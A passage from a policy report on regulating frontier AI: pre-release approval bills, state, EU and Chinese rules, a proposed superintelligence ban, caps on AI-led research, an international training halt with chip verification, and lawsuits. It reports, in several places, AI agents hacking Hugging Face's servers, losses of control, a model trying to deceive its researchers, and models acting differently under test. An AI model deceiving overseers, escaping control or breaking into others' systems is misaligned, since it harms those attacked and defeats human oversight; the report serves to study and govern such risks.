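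Developers have also seen that a dispute with the government can harm their business. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California found one such designation unconstitutional in August, and an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September. The case shows that procurement is a weak safety measure, because the government can use its leverage to have safeguards removed as well as added. Procurement also gives officials no leverage over a developer with no federal customers, such as a foreign company that publishes its models' weights.

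### Bills in Congress

The federal bill that comes closest to requiring government approval before release is S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. A developer that complied could release a model even if it did badly in the tests, unless Congress later adopted the permanent system that the department would have to propose.

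Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. Frontier developers would need one of these auditors but would not have to follow its advice. The draft would also override many state laws, a provision that lost it most Democratic support. By July its sponsors were trying to pass it in pieces.

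The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development (a later section covers such orders). Sexton complains that neither text requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a given model should be released. Another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law and give it up to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed.

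None of these has become law, and any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses. The next Congress can take up the same texts, but it will have to restart the legislative process.

### The flaw in OpenAI's blueprint

In early June, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line reading of the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, found that two other provisions greatly weaken the evaluation requirement.

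CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. A developer that disagreed could release the model after publishing the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for reviewing a model because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release it without penalty. This would be most likely when many models were being released, which is also when careful review matters most. For example, if CAISI could carry out two 30-day reviews at a time, the deadline was 30 days, and four companies submitted models in the same week, two of the models could legally be released without a CAISI review.

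The companies' incentives make this worse. They would help develop the methods CAISI uses and could influence its budget through lobbying. Under the deadline rule, a weak CAISI would not delay their releases. If a missed deadline meant a longer wait, they would have a reason to want CAISI well staffed. Khan suggests either funding that keeps pace with the work or a different default when CAISI misses a deadline, such as a time-limited extension.

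Khan grants that OpenAI's design has the advantage that no single government office could censor a release. For most harms, publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough. They are weakest for a catastrophe, because a court can only deal with it after it has happened.

The blueprint also has a timing problem. It would have federal law displace state rules on the same risks, which Congress could do in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop measures of loss of control or of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design or train their own successors. Until it had those measures, the federal duties could not work, and the state duties they replaced would be gone. Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, differs on the main point by proposing testing modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails.

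### State, European and Chinese rules

California's SB 53 requires every developer it covers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is released. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, including sending the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This requirement covers models nobody plans to sell, which the federal order does not, but the state can only read the summaries.

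In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which OpenAI's blueprint groups with the New York and California laws as sharing the same core requirements.

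Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who checks AI developers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let private bodies licensed by the attorney general certify models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would have made certification or an audit a condition of release. AB 1405 does address a problem with the federal plans for private auditors, under which a developer chooses and pays its own examiner.

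The European Union gets information about new models earliest. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers book computing well in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends or before it starts. This is one of the few duties governments impose that can arise before a model exists. The Commission learns that a large model is coming and who is building it, but cannot refuse the training run.

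Providers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice send the Commission a report on each model's risks, normally by the time it goes on the market, but they can release the model without waiting for a reply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Because the Commission can act the day after a release, these powers may deter companies from releasing risky models in Europe even though they do not need approval first.

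China comes closest to requiring government approval before release. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if its service could influence public opinion. This is formally a filing, but in practice the service cannot launch until the regulator accepts it. Under technical guidance from 2024, the company should prepare at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable, and the model must decline at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

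China's pre-release tests focus on content, especially political content. A model that was excellent at hacking power stations could pass them. The rules also exempt research and services that the public in mainland China cannot use, so a company may build and use a model internally without filing it with regulators. China's example shows that a state can hold back chatbots until officials are satisfied, and that companies can still release competitive models under such a system. It offers little evidence about whether officials could assess dangerous capabilities.

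### Lessons from drugs and aircraft

Supporters of mandatory approval usually point to medicines, and the history of American drug law bears directly on OpenAI's deadline. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 the FDA gave the application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, to a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey. She thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company gave up, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress ended the rule that allowed a drug to be sold automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

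The refusal did not protect everyone, because the company had already given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients, and some American children were born with the same injuries. Regulators therefore began requiring companies to file their plans before testing a new drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the tests. Similarly, a prototype aircraft needs a special certificate before its first test flight. An AI law that copied only the final approval would leave out these controls on dangerous testing.

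Delay is the best-documented drawback. Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, concedes that the FDA can take years or even decades, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 reform had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although the number had begun falling earlier and some of the missing drugs would not have worked. The FDA's target for an ordinary drug review is now about ten months. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra within three months, so a review that long would end well after the model was out of date. Deadlines can shorten reviews, but Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. The agency disputed this finding.

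A long review also favours companies with enough money to wait. Khan compares mandatory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth for start-ups entering frontier AI development. Whether this burden matters depends on the threshold for review and on who pays. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt most newcomers, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. It therefore makes more sense to exempt small companies from the fees than from the test.

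Opponents also fear that officials would make approval decisions for political reasons, and after the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic that fear is no longer hypothetical. But the government imposed those restrictions without an approval law. A statute could require officials to give reasons, limit how long a refusal lasts and allow an appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections. ARI wants such a procedure for the most serious cases, though it would not stop a president from pressuring the reviewers, particularly if they report to the White House.

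The objection about weak science is harder to answer. A drug reviewer can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control over AI, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months, modelled on those for nuclear sites and pathogens. Six months looks optimistic given Khan's comparison with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, under which officials had still not settled after four years what counts as an incident.

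A regulator that relies on the manufacturer for its facts can miss dangers even when the science is mature. The US aviation authority let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and its own officials did not fully understand the plane's new flight-control software. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A government that approved frontier models with CAISI's present staff would depend on the developers at least as heavily, and its approval would lead customers to trust a model that nobody outside the company had properly examined. A narrower power would suit the present state of testing better. Officials could delay a model's release for a fixed period if it did badly on a specific test or the developer withheld evidence, and they would have to publish their reasons for extending the delay.

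## Limits on training and on AI that builds AI

When officials delay a release, the developer can still use the finished model to build the next one. A few proposals would take effect earlier, when a company plans a training run or hands research over to AI. Some would require permission for large runs, others would ban systems with certain traits or cap the research that AI does on AI, and the most ambitious would have several countries halt together. None of these proposals is law. The nearest US precedent is Executive Order 14110, which until January 2025 required companies to tell the government about plans to train the largest models. The government could not block those plans, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the order never required companies to run particular tests.

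### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders' announcement referred to the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would permanently ban some systems and temporarily pause others.

The bill's ban covers superintelligence, defined as a system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

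The ban also covers systems well short of that. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, even inside a company, if it has a single "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and mentions another, getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

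The pause would cover systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train, the same figure as in the EU AI Act. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. An administration that disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

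According to Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would impose up to 20 years in prison on people who violate or try to circumvent these rules. They compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

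Only the pause clearly applies before a model exists, because developers usually discover traits such as deception by testing a model they already have. The bill partly makes up for this by punishing reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer that trained a model despite an obvious risk of a banned trait could be guilty even if it didn't want the trait. The ban would then work through fear of prosecution. How early it worked would depend on how well developers could forecast their models' abilities, and the record of recent forecasts makes it doubtful that they could do this well.

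### Whether the ban would catch existing systems

Reason's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories have already built. The sponsors support this in their own press release, where they wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. OpenAI's agents hacked into computers at Hugging Face this way. GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their models would help novices build biological weapons. Self-modification is harder to judge because it is unclear whether it includes an agent rewriting the software around it but not its own weights.

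The criticism is therefore largely right about frontier models, and it may extend to much weaker ones. The 10²⁵ figure applies only to the pause, so the ban on traits, read literally, would also cover a small chatbot that can keep up a lie in a party game. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of medical breakthroughs, but a ban on possession would go further than a pause, because companies would have to give up models their customers use every day. The sponsors could fix much of this by setting a measured level for each trait or by exempting models that exist when the law takes effect. They seem to have narrowed one definition already. The summary of 3 September counted a system as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while reports of the introduced bill mention only exceeding it.

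Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill has little chance in the present Congress. But several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. British lawmakers have a bill with the same aim, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. The full bill uses that term once without defining it, so a narrower bill would have to define it.

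### What a cap on AI research would measure

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) defines this as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". The state does not have this power yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

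Anthropic's figures illustrate how hard such a cap would be to apply. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. In *AI is now building its own successor*, Barrett (2026) reported disclosures from two leading laboratories that week about AI's growing role in building the next models.

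Under California's definition, Anthropic arguably did no recursive self-improvement in August, because people supervised the work that Claude led. The Sanders-Casar bill applies to what a system can do, not how much a company uses it, so the same work suggests that Claude has a banned trait and may already have had it in February. A cap on the share of work led by AI would fall between these readings, but somebody would have to decide what "led" means. If a researcher chooses a question and Claude designs, runs and writes up forty experiments, either could be considered the leader. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to decide. A company near the limit could also lower its share by having a person sign off on each step. Anthropic's share rose more than 26-fold in six months, so a regulator that reviewed its cap once a year would probably find that the company had long since passed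 it.

The pace of progress is closer to what worries people about self-improvement. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But an estimate like this requires months of data and measures only past progress. It also requires better evidence than companies have sometimes supplied. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in May, it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR faulted for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

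A regulator could instead limit what AI systems may do without a person's agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse takes this approach in a plan for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that equals humans in every cognitive area. A board of technical experts would have to approve the training of each new model and set red lines on the authority of AI systems. Human oversight would increase as AI sped up the research. For example, the board might forbid AI systems from starting a training run, altering the tools that monitor them, or allocating themselves more computing power.

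This is the most practical of the options because inspectors could check such permissions before work begins and compare them with the logs afterwards. It also gives "human input" a testable meaning. Its weakness is that it relies on human review, and an engineer who approves 200 experiments a day is hardly reviewing them. Inspectors would therefore also need to know how long approvals take and how often someone refuses.

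Hastings-Woodhouse would also require reports to the board every quarter, whenever a model shows a listed capability, and whenever "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for better algorithms, grows by a set factor. Company frameworks had used factors of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew tenfold, OpenAI's factor would trigger three reports and the other two would trigger one each. The plan requires a report on a capability well before it reaches the level for a pause, so that the board has time to act. The government owns the laboratory in this imagined project, whereas a regulator of private companies would need a legal right to the same logs.

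### An international halt, step by step

A national limit does not bind developers in other countries. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, have drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt lasting decades.

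The United States and China would sign first and form an executive council, which could later admit other states with power over AI development. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. The authors expect most other countries to join, either to gain security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses or to avoid sanctions.

Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that nobody could train an equal of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in the same way again, since it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

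The agreement would also restrict research on more capable general AI and research that could defeat its own monitoring. Scher and colleagues call this normally a bad idea, but a cap on computing alone would wear out. They use an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. The time t until an unmonitored run of 10²² operations achieves what once took 10²⁴ then follows from

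3ᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

With the 60-fold yearly fall at the top of the range in *The Closing Window*, it would take just over one year.

To enforce the limits, members would have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for them using sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

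That number fits the thresholds fairly well. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed, 16 chips need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Their owner could therefore evade the approval rule but not, in practice, the prohibition. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in 29 days, and at the same price the chips would cost about $31 million. The authors therefore reject the argument that new production will soon dwarf the existing stock, since the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, however small their share of the total.

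At the monitored sites, inspectors would first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. They would check that permitted training uses only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research. They would also interview researchers, which the paper considers manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

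| Verification method | What it could establish | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls and supply-chain records | Where new chips go | In use, but not for an AI agreement |
| Intelligence gathering and monitoring of electricity use | Where hidden data centres might be | Existing techniques that no AI agreement yet uses |
| Inspectors with continuous physical access | What the chips at a known site are doing | Possible now, with precedents in nuclear inspection |
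| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Whether banned research continues | Possible now, though they depend on people talking |
| Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chip | Whether it is training a model or running one | Proposed; members would have to develop them |
| Remote attestation, in which a chip sends signed proof of its activity | The same, without a visit | Early stage |

The remote methods would need fewer inspectors and reveal fewer commercial secrets, but they cannot replace the search for chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the owner of an undeclared chip could decline to install the necessary update.

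If a member or an outside state broke the limits, the other members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then disrupt the project by "other means at their disposal", a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or force. The paper compares this to past interventions against violators of arms-control agreements. Against states that never join, members would rely mainly on export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The restrictions could end once, for example, researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years and agreed on methods for superintelligence.

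### "Pacing the Frontier"

Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for such an agreement, and they propose building up to it in stages. A more modest idea has wide support inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They argue that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They ask the US government to back international work on the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

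A copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, as well as the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan.

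The statement asks for tools and leaves open when anyone should use them. It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, which helps explain why so many senior people could sign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. A company can support such a request without immediately giving anything up. But work on verification now would make a later agreement more credible, because most of the methods a halt would need are unfinished or untried on AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi argues that without this groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate or do so by much worse means.

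Some state lawmakers want the companies to begin without waiting for the federal government. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing, and to work together until safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability. An agreement among companies has the same verification problem as one among countries, because each must know that the others have slowed down. Outside evaluators with access to training plans could help verify this. Competition law could be another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

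### Objections to a halt

A halt would give up useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with costs to industry and financial markets and the loss of the American lead. They would keep today's models in use and exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but specialised systems cannot replace every benefit of a better general model. Whether the loss is worth it depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, and the evidence for that is expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand has little reason to accept decades without better general models.

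A related objection is that AI could do safety research, so a cap on automated research would hold back work that might make AI safe. The authors reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too unreliable to trust with it. This is a good reason not to depend on automated safety research, but it does not rule out allowing some under supervision. A cap on what AI may do without approval could allow that, but the Sanders-Casar ban on possessing such systems could not.

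Critics also fear that a government able to track chips, inspect training runs and keep lists of researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several states. But the initial council would consist of two governments with no outside body above them, and one of them already censors AI output.

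Rivals outside an agreement could also limit how long a pause lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. These estimates support an agreement over a unilateral ban, but President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he describes AI development as a race. Even a six-month national pause would be long enough to finish an overdue safety review, for instance, if the country were willing to lose its lead.

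Secret projects are harder to address. The paper says it is difficult to predict how well its safeguards would work, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a suspected secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement. A member could also leave openly and soon resume training on its existing chips. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might make resuming take a decade or more. The proposal does not require this, in order to preserve the benefits of current AI, and relies on verification and enforcement instead.

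Their argument against waiting has become more pressing since they wrote it. The agreement limits training, on the assumption that no existing model is dangerous merely to run. If existing models can do much of the research that produces better algorithms, a state could make progress by running them, without any prohibited training. The authors acknowledge that members would then have to control the use of models too, which would require more intrusive inspections. Claude's share of Anthropic's research in August suggests that an agreement negotiated now would need such controls from the start.

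## Who answers for the decision and the harm

Most limits on training still require new laws, but courts can already hear claims about harm caused by AI systems. In November 2026 California and a group of nonprofits each sued leading developers. Answering for a harm can mean explaining the decision behind it, compensating the people it hurt, or being punished, and a measure can impose one of these without the others. An incident-reporting rule requires a developer to explain what happened but not to compensate anyone. A no-fault fund, like those many countries have for vaccine injuries, compensates victims without a finding of blame. A civil penalty punishes the company, but the money usually goes to the state.

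### One injury, four possible defendants

Suppose a pharmacy chain renews prescriptions with an AI agent that runs on another company's hosted model. A pharmacist tells the agent to clear the backlog before closing time. The agent skips a dosage check and approves twice the right dose for a patient, who ends up in hospital.

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, but common-law courts mostly reserve it for activities that remain dangerous no matter how carefully they are done, such as blasting. Product liability is also strict in principle, since the patient need only prove that a defective product caused the injury. But when the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts also require proof that a safer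 design was feasible, which reintroduces much of the dispute over whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

| Defendant | Negligence: the patient must prove | Strict liability: the patient must prove | Product liability: the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It left out tests or safeguards that a careful developer would have used | Supplying such a model is dangerous even with every care | The model was defective and the defect caused the overdose |
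| Pharmacy chain | It gave the agent too much freedom or did not check its work | Renewing prescriptions by AI is dangerous even with every care | It sold the system or substantially altered it, and the system was defective |
| Pharmacist | The instruction was careless, or the pharmacist ignored a warning | Hardly ever available | Not available, because the pharmacist sold no product |
| Agent | Not available, because the law does not treat it as a person | Not available | Not available, because the agent is at most the product |

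The developer probably has the most money, but the claim against it is the hardest to prove. There is no settled standard of care for training a model, the developer holds most of the records, and it will argue that the chain should have made the dosage check impossible to skip. It may also argue that a model is a service, not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule on the point.

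The chain is easier to sue because it chose the agent, owes its patients a duty of care, and is normally liable for its employees' mistakes. But the claim tends to fail if the chain followed accepted practice and could not have foreseen the error. The pharmacist could not see how the agent worked and probably cannot pay for a long hospital stay.

Defendants have tried to blame the software. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a refund. California has since barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were not careless or that the system did not cause the harm.

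If the agent had overcharged the patient instead, most of these claims would fail, because negligence and product liability seldom cover purely financial losses. An accident during training involves fewer parties, since one company is developer, deployer and user. Criminal punishment is harder, because American law on computer intrusion generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

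### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

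It also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the claimant shows that this is likely. This removes much of the advantage that the developer has over the patient from holding the records.

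Under the old rules a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by an update, or by the lack of one needed for safety, as long as the manufacturer still controls the product, as the provider of a hosted model nearly always does. A substantial modification counts as a new product and restarts the ten-year period for claims, so a large enough update after 9 December could probably bring an older model under the new rules.

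The directive's main limit is that only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Hugging Face could not have used it, because Hugging Face is a company and its servers are business property. The directive also does not cover a research model that its developer runs only in the United States. Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes it. Developers of frontier models are likely to use this defence, because their models' abilities often surprise them. The Commission also proposed a directive to help with negligence claims over AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

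### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by telling the public it tested its models in secure, closely watched environments when it did not. He also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a violation of rights that a whole community shares, because it endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

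Much depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Bonta argues that it could have, because the company removed safeguards from models it knew were unpredictable and missed weeks of warnings. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the attack involved about 700 agents, and OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Attorneys general had made a similar point in August, in a letter sent by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) that faulted OpenAI for not confirming that its isolated environment was in fact isolated.

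OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case has only begun, and Bonta's claims are still allegations.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take any profits from those practices, and penalise each of two defendants $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as the violations, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which OpenAI would hardly notice. But the total depends on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson by counting each misleading marketing communication as a violation. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other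 incidents*, adds that Bonta wants money restored to people and organisations that lost it. But restitution under this law returns what a defendant took, so it would probably not pay for Hugging Face's repairs.

Public nuisance claims have a mixed record against manufacturers. Ten Californian cities and counties brought one against lead paint makers, who settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to the sale of opioids, partly because it did not want judges to take over policymaking.

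### The suits to stop development

Four days before Bonta, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. But the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks only a court order, not money. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the nonprofits call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. The first two concern development, so an order against those practices could bind a company before it trains a model.

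The nonprofits suing the AI companies use the chief executives' own warnings as evidence that the companies know the danger, but a general warning about the technology does not prove that a particular training run is unlawful. The nonprofits must also show that they themselves have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the case may survive that challenge. A judge could still decline to supervise a whole industry and leave the question to the legislature. By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

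Several states want similar orders. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June on claims including negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending in mid-November. The eight states that sued in October want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

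After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The suit may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, so the timing is weak evidence that it did. Companies also face legal risk if they slow down together, since a separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to do so.

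### Naming a senior manager in advance

Florida named Altman after the alleged harm, but British banking regulators want to know who is responsible before any harm occurs. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime began in 2016 in response.

Under the regime, a bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior role. It gives each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and keeps a map of who is in charge of what, so that every important area should have an owner. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager responsible for that area, but only if it proves that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped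 the idea before it took effect.

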